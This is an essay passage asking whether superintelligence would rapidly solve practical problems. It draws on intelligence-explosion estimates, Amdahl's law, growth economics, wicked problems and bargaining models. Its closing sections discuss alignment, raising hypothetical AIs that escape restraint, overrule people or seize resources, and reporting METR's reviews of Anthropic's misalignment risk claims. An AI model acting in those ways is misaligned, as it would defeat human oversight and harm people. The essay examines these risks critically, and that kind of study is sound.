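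Almost none of the definitions in the table would count this as a singularity. Vinge and Wood require machines to surpass people in all areas, and Chalmers requires machines that create more intelligent machines, which a proof about prime numbers does not show. Economic growth might hardly change. According to Wood, Singularity University, which teaches courses about fast-improving technologies, uses "singularity" more loosely for the disruption of a single field, such as photography when digital cameras replaced film. Eden and colleagues likewise asked their contributors whether it made sense to speak of a singularity in one activity, such as chess. In this looser sense, mathematics may be having its singularity now, though that would not help a person with malaria.

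Finally, suppose that medicine makes a century of progress in ten years, as Amodei thinks possible. Assume first that the AI systems doing the research are no cleverer than good human scientists, but work faster and in enormous numbers. This is not a singularity as Chalmers, Eden or Wood define it, because there is no superintelligence. Vinge would probably agree, though his category of weakly superhuman minds might include systems that think much faster than people. Kurzweil could count it, since technology would be changing very fast and transforming people's lives.

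If the systems were superintelligent instead, more of the definitions would apply, but Wood's might not, because it requires the outcome to be practically impossible to foresee. Amodei has already predicted specific results, such as a 95 per cent fall in cancer deaths. If his predictions came true, the outcome would have been foreseeable, at least in medicine.

Even the problem-solving sense fits this case only partly. Medicine is only one field, so poverty and energy shortages might remain. A century of medical progress might also leave many diseases uncured, as the last century of it did.

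### A forecast attached to a definition

Superintelligence could arrive without ending any disease, and medicine could end many diseases on its own. Most writers who predict that the singularity will solve practical problems therefore define it in some other way and add the solutions as a forecast, as Kurzweil does with disease and poverty. Such forecasts may be right, but evidence that the singularity will happen is not enough to support them.

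People go wrong when they treat the forecast as part of the definition. Suppose someone argues that the singularity has begun, that diseases disappear in the singularity, and that diseases will therefore soon disappear. The first statement might be true if "singularity" means that AI has started to speed up its own development. The second is true by definition in the problem-solving sense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two statements use the word in different senses. Accepting the argument could do harm if, for example, a health minister stopped buying mosquito nets that people still needed.

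Critics can make the reverse mistake of rejecting every definition because one fails. Sandberg noticed that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss the whole idea as physically impossible. But curing cancer, for example, does not require anything to become infinite. Others might see that hospitals have not changed and conclude that there is no singularity of any kind, and so no danger from superintelligence, even though a superintelligence could be dangerous before it cured anyone.

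The simplest way to avoid these mistakes is to replace the word "singularity" with what it means. For example, "AI has begun to speed up its own development, so malaria will soon be gone" plainly lacks a reason to think that faster progress in AI would produce equally fast progress against malaria.

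## Whether greater intelligence would solve practical problems quickly

The argument that superintelligence would solve practical problems quickly has three premises: AI will come to far exceed human ability, a lack of intelligence is the main thing delaying solutions, and people and machines can do the remaining work, such as testing and building, quickly. If all three are true, and the machines pursue the aims people give them, most practical problems should disappear within a few decades of the arrival of superintelligence.

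The conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If the claim about ability has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each of the other two has an 80 per cent chance if those before it are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent. The premises can also be truer for some problems than for others. If a lack of ideas holds up the treatment of Alzheimer's disease more than the control of tuberculosis, greater intelligence would help more with Alzheimer's.

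### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out the size of each improvement compared with the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this for software alone. The paper considers a case in which AI systems do all AI research but nobody adds any computer chips, so progress can come only from better programs and training methods. If progress still kept speeding up, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, which could be very fast because it would not require new factories.

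In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling needs more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the researchers must write 2 papers, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. Yudkowsky's halving series had the same form but did not account for rising difficulty.

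In the general version, r is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total amount of research doubles. When the software does the research itself, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

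| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | About 32 times the capacity after ten months, then slower and slower |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000 times the capacity after a year |
| 1.4 | 18 per cent shorter | Infinite after about five and a half months |
| 3 | 37 per cent shorter | Infinite after less than three months |

The infinities mean only that the model must fail before then, and Forethought expected physical limits to slow progress eventually. The important question is whether r is above 1. For computer vision, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

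Four of these five estimates favour an explosion, but none is firm. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers, whose average quality may have changed. Its figure for computer vision is based on the computing power needed to train a system, while the example above depends on the computing power needed to run one. Forethought acknowledged both problems.

Fixed hardware also limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once and how quickly they can train a new system, which can take months. If r were 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days, which is impossible if every doubling needs a three-month training run. Forethought replied that better software has also reduced the computation that experiments and training need, so both could speed up too. This may work for a while, but an experiment on a small system does not always show what a large one will do.

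Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, doubted that intelligence could rise so far. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his blog The Technium, he asked "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so ability rises at a steady rate. Kelly took this to mean that only the effort was growing exponentially.

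Kelly's suspicion that human ability is close to the limit now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems in a single night in October. Even in mathematics, its best subject, the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it. Kelly's other claim, that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, has held up better, as has Forste's similar argument on the Extropians list. It is reasonable to expect AI to far exceed people at research done on a computer, with or without an intelligence explosion, but how soon it could do the same in a laboratory or a hospital is much less certain.

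### Thinking and finding out

Kelly's best-known objection is to "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing research. People need experiments, which produce contradictory data and lead to more experiments, and living cells take time to respond. He also argued that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

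He underestimated how much can be learned from reading existing research. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of papers described the effects of fish oil on the blood and another described blood changes in Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read everything could make many more such connections, but doctors still needed the trial to find out whether Swanson was right.

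Simulation is another possible way around slow experiments. Kelly argues in The Technium that a model can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses centuries ahead without modelling the weather on Earth. In biology, however, people often do not know which details they can safely ignore, so they have to test a model against living things, and those tests can go only as fast as the biological processes involved.

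The AI systems that predict protein shapes show the value of simulation and its dependence on experiment. They first had to learn from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over five decades. They then predicted the shapes of more than 200 million other proteins, which is more than experimenters could have measured.

A cleverer researcher can also learn more from each experiment. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds kills a parasite and a test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time could take 85 years. Instead, the researcher can number them from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten at once. After a month, the mixtures that kill the parasite show which digits of the right compound's number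 are 1, and the remaining digits are 0.

This works only if exactly one compound is effective and the others do not interfere with it. A laboratory with enough money could get the same result without a clever design by running all the tests at once, and a thousand AI researchers directing a thousand robots could do a great deal of work in parallel. But neither good design nor parallel work helps much when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, which is why Amodei did not expect a century of medical progress in a single year.

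Kelly accepted that AI would significantly accelerate discovery. He argued against claims of instant progress, such as Yudkowsky's claim that transhumans would solve everything in seconds, and he was right. His argument is much weaker against a forecast that allows ten or twenty years.

He also gives reasons to think that intelligence is one requirement among several, but none to think that it is unimportant. How much it matters depends on the problem. Researchers still disagree about the cause of Alzheimer's disease, so a better idea could make an enormous difference. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs have been able to cure most cases since the 1950s. A superintelligence might invent a vaccine that makes those drugs unnecessary, but a lack of intelligence is not the main reason people die of tuberculosis now.

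### Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems might require too much calculation for any mind to solve. The investment firm Pebblebed makes this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, mainly to reassure people who fear superintelligence. Computer scientists can define a problem's hardness precisely, without regard to who or what is trying to solve it, whereas "intelligence" has no agreed mathematical definition. On this view, hard problems would constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people. If so, they would also limit what it could do for people.

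A standard example of a hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With the best general methods, the time needed roughly doubles with each extra city. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

The yes-or-no version of this problem, which asks whether there is a route shorter than a given length, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed route quickly, and a quick method for finding one would also give quick methods for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remained open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that he was confident no such method exists, but did not expect to see a proof in his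 lifetime "by man or machine".

Even if he is right, people may not need such a method. Hardness in this sense concerns the worst cases and exact answers. In 2006, mathematicians found the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 points. A delivery company would be content with a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest. Fortnow pointed out that P and NP could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. In an earlier post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he could think of few real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that still required a proof that P equals NP.

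The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how far theory and practice can diverge. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers had proposed in 1999 that every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows roughly as

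2^(n log log n / √log n)

if constant factors in the exponent are ignored. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company published a refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered.

The discovery will not help anyone solve a practical problem of this kind. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The method also gives nothing new for the shortest-route problem, as Computational Complexity noted, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

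The refutation does weaken Pebblebed's case in another way. Pebblebed described complexity theory as an extremely strong mathematical structure, but much of what researchers believe about hardness is conjecture, and one widely used conjecture lasted only 27 years. Computer scientists have proved that some problems are hard. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, which no efficient program can solve, but curing malaria does not require solving it.

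In medicine, checking an answer can take longer than finding it. To test a new cancer drug, doctors have to give it to patients and wait to see how long they live. Computational hardness is therefore probably not the main obstacle.

### When one step stays slow

A simple formula shows how much a slow step matters. Suppose that a share p of the time a job takes becomes s times as fast, while the rest stays the same. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

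1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. As s grows without limit, the result approaches 1/(1 − p) and never exceeds it.

A drug might take ten years to develop, with four for discovery and laboratory work and six for trials in people. If AI made the first part a thousand times as fast, those four years would shrink to about a day and a half. The trials would still take six years, so the whole process would be only 1.67 times as fast. Making the first part ten times as fast would achieve almost all of this gain, cutting the total to 6.4 years.

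| Share of the time that speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent, as for the drug | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The formula measures how long one drug takes, not how many drugs can go through the process at the same time. As in Amodei's forecast, a thousand good candidates could reach patients in the same six years if there were enough clinics and volunteers.

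The calculation also assumes that the list of steps stays the same. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Suppose researchers have to try three drugs in succession, learning from each failure, and each takes the full ten years. Instant discovery would cut the total from 30 years to 18. An AI that understood the disease well enough to choose the right drug first would cut it to six. Greater intelligence can therefore save more time by avoiding failed trials than by speeding up the search for candidates.

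Trials can also be shorter. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Making and testing the vaccine took more than 99 per cent of those 11 months, so a superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days. The process was still far faster than usual for a vaccine because governments paid for factories before they knew the results, companies overlapped the stages of testing, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials quickly showed whether the vaccine worked. Decades of earlier research on related viruses and mRNA also helped.

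Treatments for other diseases cannot be tested as quickly. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers may have to wait ten years, unless they find an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the result. AI might find such a sign, but researchers would first have to check it against patients who had already been followed for long enough. If good records of such patients exist, the wait could shrink to months, but there are none yet for a completely new treatment, such as one that slows ageing.

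### Growth and resistance in the 1998 debate

The critics who answered Vinge in 1998 had already raised most of these doubts, though they discussed the economy more than medicine. Hanson argued that cleverer or faster minds would make some kinds of work cheaper, which would boost the economy once but not permanently raise its growth rate. Average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century, and engineers had acquired much better computers, but chips had kept improving at about the same pace. He thought engineers' design problems had become harder as the engineers became more capable.

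On the Extropians list, he added that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that the great increase in computer speed during the twentieth century had hardly changed the rate of growth. So growth did not seem to depend directly on the speed of minds or machines.

Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would overtake human brains in a few decades, and problem-solving might then increase a millionfold or more. Hanson answered that even if total computing power determined growth, it might double only about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But an economy that doubled every two years would grow by 41 per cent a year and be 32 times as large after a decade. Hanson's answer was a fair objection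 to a singularity that takes days, but it would not rule out one that solves practical problems over twenty years.

Finney also worried about "social shear", in which laboratories produce ideas much faster than society can use them, and some people rush ahead while others hold back. Hanson said the economy had long had more ideas than people could put into practice. If he is right, a lack of ideas is not usually what holds up progress. But companies' unused ideas are mostly modest, and people would probably adopt a larger advance, such as a pill that reversed Alzheimer's disease.

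Gregory Benford doubted growth without limit on more general grounds. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. He gave no equation, but one is easy to write. In the hyperbolic growth formula from the start of the subject, add a factor that falls to zero as N approaches some limit K:

dN/dt = (N²/C)(1 − N/K)

While N is much smaller than K, the curve looks as if it will become infinite, but growth then slows and N never passes K. Benford had in mind breakdowns, power failures and angry people. He wrote that a few minds might race ahead in thought but would still depend on everyone else for physical power.

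He did not estimate the limit, K. If K were twice the present level of technology, growth would stop before many problems were solved. If K were a thousand times the present level, resistance would still prevent infinite growth, which few people expect anyway, but there would be time to end most diseases before growth stopped.

Max More thought that a superintelligence would need money and cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A large enough surge would still be a singularity in the sense of rapidly solving most practical problems.

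### Adoption at human speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a similar view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for one of his talks, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan distinguishes AI methods from the applications built with them and from the adoption of those applications. A new method may appear suddenly, but he expects even transformative effects to unfold slowly, because every later stage has its own speed limit.

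In slides for a talk, Narayanan compared AI to electricity in factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Self-driving cars also took decades, he argued, because engineers had to put cars on real roads, learn from their mistakes and improve the cars before they could safely deploy more. He noted that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

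Those figures describe an early stage, and use has since grown. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepted that the effects might arrive gradually at first, but denied that this made AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because a slow start can be followed by either slow or fast change. AI also differs from electricity in that an AI system can plan a factory's new layout and help train the staff, which an electric motor could not do. The factory's owner still has to trust the plan and pay for it, and moving the walls takes as long as before unless robots can do it faster.

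### An economy of weak links

Some economists include bottlenecks in their models of growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the result. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones observes that computers multiply and invert tables of numbers almost instantly, while people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

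Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and in Jones's model an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the economy that becomes unlimited and free, and 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. If AI could do half of all tasks, measured by their share of the economy, without limit or cost, output would double. Raising output tenfold would take 90 per cent of tasks. The largest gains therefore come near the end of automation, when few tasks are left to hold back output.

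The chain in the model can change. Each time a business automates a task, it moves the task from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti estimated that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's had at theirs. Over fifty years, that difference compounds to more than a factor of four. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises their finding that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

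The forecasts from this work vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that the paper suggests output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4 per cent must be on top of ordinary growth, since growth of 2 per cent a year alone would add about 32 per cent by 2040. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), which summarised Jones's essay, likewise forecasts only modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

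In a faster scenario from the same research, every kind of machine improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. At that rate, the economy would double in less than six years. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent, because he expects automation to happen earlier.

Much of the disagreement is about whether any task will remain that only people can do. Past automation always left some, so historical data can show how much those tasks slowed growth but not what would happen without them. Jones accepts that growth could accelerate if AI and robots learned to do everything. Even then, solving a problem can involve delays that no worker controls, such as the time a tumour takes to grow back or a tree takes to reach full height.

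Economic growth is also an imperfect measure of solved problems. A cheap cure for Alzheimer's disease could add little to measured output, or even reduce it by closing care homes, and still be one of the greatest achievements in medicine. So a forecast of slow growth does not rule out fast progress against particular diseases. But Jones warns that weak links could make harm come sooner than benefits. Production needs every link to work, so an attacker can disrupt it by breaking just one.

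### Theorems, drugs and growth in 2026

In July 2026, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Thinking was almost the whole job, so p in the formula was close to 1, and there was no slow step to wait for. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can have new ideas and that good ideas can settle a question overnight, but they are no evidence that the other steps in medicine or engineering have become faster.

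Where a job includes physical work, faster thinking may only move the bottleneck to a later stage. If AI let a biologist come up with ten times as many hypotheses, but her laboratory could test no more than before, she would mainly have a longer queue of untested ideas. She would gain more if AI also helped her choose which ones to test first.

Drug development fits the same pattern. With rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, AI shortened the part of the work that was already the shortest. Insilico Medicine says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to naming the drug candidate, and it finished that work in early 2021. More than five years later, the drug was still in trials. Its new trial has to be long because the disease gets worse slowly.

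We cannot judge all AI-designed drugs by one, and Insilico designed this one with systems far weaker than those of 2026. If newer systems choose better targets, more of their drugs should pass their trials, and the saving would be much larger. Nobody can know this yet, because drugs designed in 2026 have not had time to finish trials.

Economic growth has not accelerated either. According to Jones, American growth has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a rate at which output takes about 35 years to double. This is evidence against the view that AI has already transformed the economy. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because Jones and Bayesian Investor would both have expected a figure like this in 2026. Their forecasts for 2040 differ so much that a few years of growth above 5 per cent in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against the slower ones.

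## Problems that need agreement or control as well as knowledge

Even if thinking, testing and building became fast, a solution would help only if people accepted it and the machines carried it out. People seem likely to accept a cure for a disease, because nearly everyone wants to be well. But Yudkowsky's list of problems to end permanently also included injustice and tyranny, and people disagree about what would count as ending those.

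### Tame and wicked problems

Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, who taught city planning there, tried to explain in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) why Americans were protesting against their planners. The planning profession had paved the streets and piped clean water into nearly every building, but people were fighting its freeways, school programmes and urban renewal schemes.

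Rittel and Webber thought that planners had dealt with most of the "tame" problems. A tame problem has a clear goal, and anyone who knows the subject can tell whether a solution meets it. Their examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. A "wicked" problem, by which they meant a tricky one, has neither feature. They considered nearly all questions of public policy wicked, including where to put a freeway and how to respond to crime.

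Poverty was their main example. If poverty means low income, the cause might be a weak economy or a lack of skills. If people lack skills, the problem may be in the schools, and if poor health keeps them from working, it may be in the clinics. Each explanation implies a remedy, so planners can't define the problem first and then hand it to an expert or a superintelligence to solve. A machine told to "end poverty" would still have to decide what poverty was or ask someone.

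Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. Some of these properties come from ignorance, which greater intelligence could reduce, and others from disagreement.

| Property | What a superintelligence could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of a policy spread for years | Better forecasts | Effects too chaotic to predict |
| Planners cannot build a freeway just to see how it works | Realistic simulations | Doubt about whether the model describes people correctly |
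| Nobody can list every possible solution | Many more proposals | The choice between them |
| Nothing in the problem tells planners when to stop | More time and resources | A decision about what is good enough |
| The same problem has many explanations | Evidence against the false ones | People who prefer an explanation that suits them |
| Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false | Clearer accounts of who gains and who loses | Different interests and values |

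Rittel and Webber went too far in claiming that people never solve social problems and only "re-solve" them. Leaded petrol was a policy problem that set the interests of powerful companies against those of the children it poisoned. Governments argued about it for decades, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, and nobody has had to settle the question again. Rittel and Webber also counted infectious disease among the easy problems and wrote that the "dread diseases" were virtually gone, eight years before doctors first described AIDS. Their distinction between tame and wicked problems is still useful, because the case for quick solutions is much better for tame ones.

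### A vaccine and a border

Suppose a superintelligence designs a malaria vaccine that protects people for life with one dose. Health workers can count cases to find out whether it works. Two rival countries can both use it, and each benefits when the other does, because fewer infected people cross the border.

Even eradicating a disease is not a completely tame problem. Wild polio has survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan despite effective vaccines, partly because some parents refuse them and militants have killed vaccinators. A superintelligence might answer the parents' doubts better than a health worker could. It might also design a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold. Nobody would then need to be persuaded, but people would lose the right to refuse, and many who wanted malaria gone would object to ending it that way.

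Now suppose two countries claim the same valley. No missing discovery explains the dispute, and new historical research might only give both sides better arguments. But intelligence could still help to prevent a war. Let the valley be worth V to each country. Country A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs the two countries c_A and c_B. Both prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share x satisfies

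pV − c_A ≤ x ≤ pV + c_B

With V at 100, even odds of winning and a war that costs each side 15, any division that gives A between 35 and 65 is better for both than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon used a model of this kind in 1995 to ask why countries go to war. One of his answers was that they misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to bluff. If each country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 65, and no division can satisfy both. Another of his answers was that a country may not trust a rival that is growing stronger to keep the bargain.

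A superintelligence that both countries trusted could tell them the real odds, watch for troop movements and suggest new arrangements, such as a lease on the road and shared rights to the river. Some early evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that British volunteers discussing divisive policies preferred group statements written by AI to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and that the groups ended up less divided. The volunteers had no armies and no territory at stake, so the study is little evidence that AI could settle a border dispute.

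The model also leaves open the main question of which division to choose. Every division between 35 and 65 avoids war, but each extra point for A is one less for B. A might claim more because its people arrived first, and B because its people are now the majority. A superintelligence could establish both facts and still find no further fact that decided between the claims. If it belonged to one of the countries, the other would have good reason to ignore its advice.

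Some disputes about values turn out to be disputes about facts. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both want to minimise accidents, so a machine that found out which side was safer would end the dispute. But he admitted he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in those terms. He also expected the planet's inhabitants to treat the question as a moral issue and pick sides partly out of loyalty to their faction. Rittel and Webber similarly argued that people tend to choose the explanation of crime that supports what they already wanted to do.

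### What abundance can and cannot share out

The best reply in defense of the singularity claim is that scarcity causes much conflict. Suppose 80 of the valley's 100 points of value come from its farmland and water. If cheap energy made food and fresh water plentiful everywhere, the valley would be worth only 20. An even chance of winning 20 points is worth 10, and a country would lose 15 by fighting, so attacking would leave it 5 points worse off on average. Neither country would gain by attacking, even if they never agreed on who owned the valley.

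But machines might also lower the cost of war. If robots did the fighting and the cost fell to 5, the same gamble would be worth +5, and a country that expected to get nothing by negotiating would again have a reason to attack.

The remaining 20 points may also be hard to buy. The valley might contain a shrine or the graves of soldiers. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Among people who considered the disputed issues sacred, adding money to a proposed peace deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as recognising a right or giving up a claim of its own, reduced both. This counts against the idea that wealth alone would settle such disputes, though a very good mediator might find the right symbolic concession sooner.

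Competition for rank has a firmer limit, because however rich people become, nobody can rise without somebody else falling. Many people care a great deal about rank. In a 1998 survey at Harvard by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The economist Fred Hirsch called things that depend on rank "positional goods", and they include the highest income and the house with the best view.

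If people competed in a hundred different activities, each of a hundred people could be the best at one, and free time would make it easier to find the right one. This works only if they care about different activities. If they all want to be president, only one can hold the office at a time, even with a superintelligence's help.

Abundance can also create disagreement. Rittel and Webber recalled that Americans had once almost unanimously supported a strategy of full employment, high productivity and more consumer goods, which would benefit everyone. As the country grew richer, some people began to worry about pollution, and some of those who had grown up in affluence turned against the consumer society. Ending hunger would probably reduce desperate conflicts but might not reduce political arguments.

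### Why the promise depends on alignment

Even a solution that everyone wants requires a machine that will carry it out. Good's promise depended on the machine being docile, while the young Yudkowsky relied on the machine's own ethics. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people could ignore the possibility that such a machine would not feel bound to do anything in particular. He had reasoned that if life had no meaning, nothing mattered anyway, so people could plan as though it had one.

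He later thought he had been wrong to assume that what is right must be the same as an argument that would compel every possible mind. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he called his old view of morality an embarrassing case of a mysterious answer to a mysterious question.

His old view still has defenders. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* challenges the claim that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Its example is a man who cares about his pain on every day except Tuesday. If he were fully rational, he would realise that the day makes no difference. Likewise, the paper argues, if there are moral truths, a mind millions of times smarter than von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

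The proviso is a large assumption, and a mind might also recognise a moral truth without caring about it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not guarantee cures for people. A machine that pursued pleasure might conclude that it could produce far more pleasure by replacing people with artificial minds that were easier to please.

Yudkowsky gave up his trust gradually. He first treated "Friendly AI" as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) defines the term as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by AI systems that can make plans in the real world. The design had to keep working as the AI became far more intelligent than its makers, so it could not rely on the AI being too stupid to escape or believing something false. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

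He considered the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis might convert the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone. He replied that the story frightens people because they all know this would be unfriendly. If an AI could fully understand what allows people to make that judgement, it might avoid the disaster without a special rule. But an AI might understand what people consider unfriendly and do it anyway.

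Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. When a problem is wicked, such a machine would be hard to check. If it overruled everyone and divided the valley in its own way, people could not easily tell whether it had superior moral judgement or a fault in its design. A machine that always obeyed its owners would be easier to check, but it might seize the valley for them.

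By the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought that both success and failure could have unlimited effects. He later lost more of his confidence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realizing that he could have a sound argument that a plan was the best available and still die. Similarly, choosing the best available alignment method does not make a machine safe if that method is not good enough.

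### How far assurance has come

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted a document that he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. Evidence from 2026 supports both halves of this view.

Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed the claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate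 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that superintelligence will solve practical problems. The reviewers were reassured mainly because the models could not do enough harm, and a machine able to end most diseases would not have that limitation. METR's agreement about the July 2026 models therefore can't extend to machines that capable.

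The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second study, on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

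Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim, especially for people who think AI is developing too quickly, but the removal means the public must trust METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

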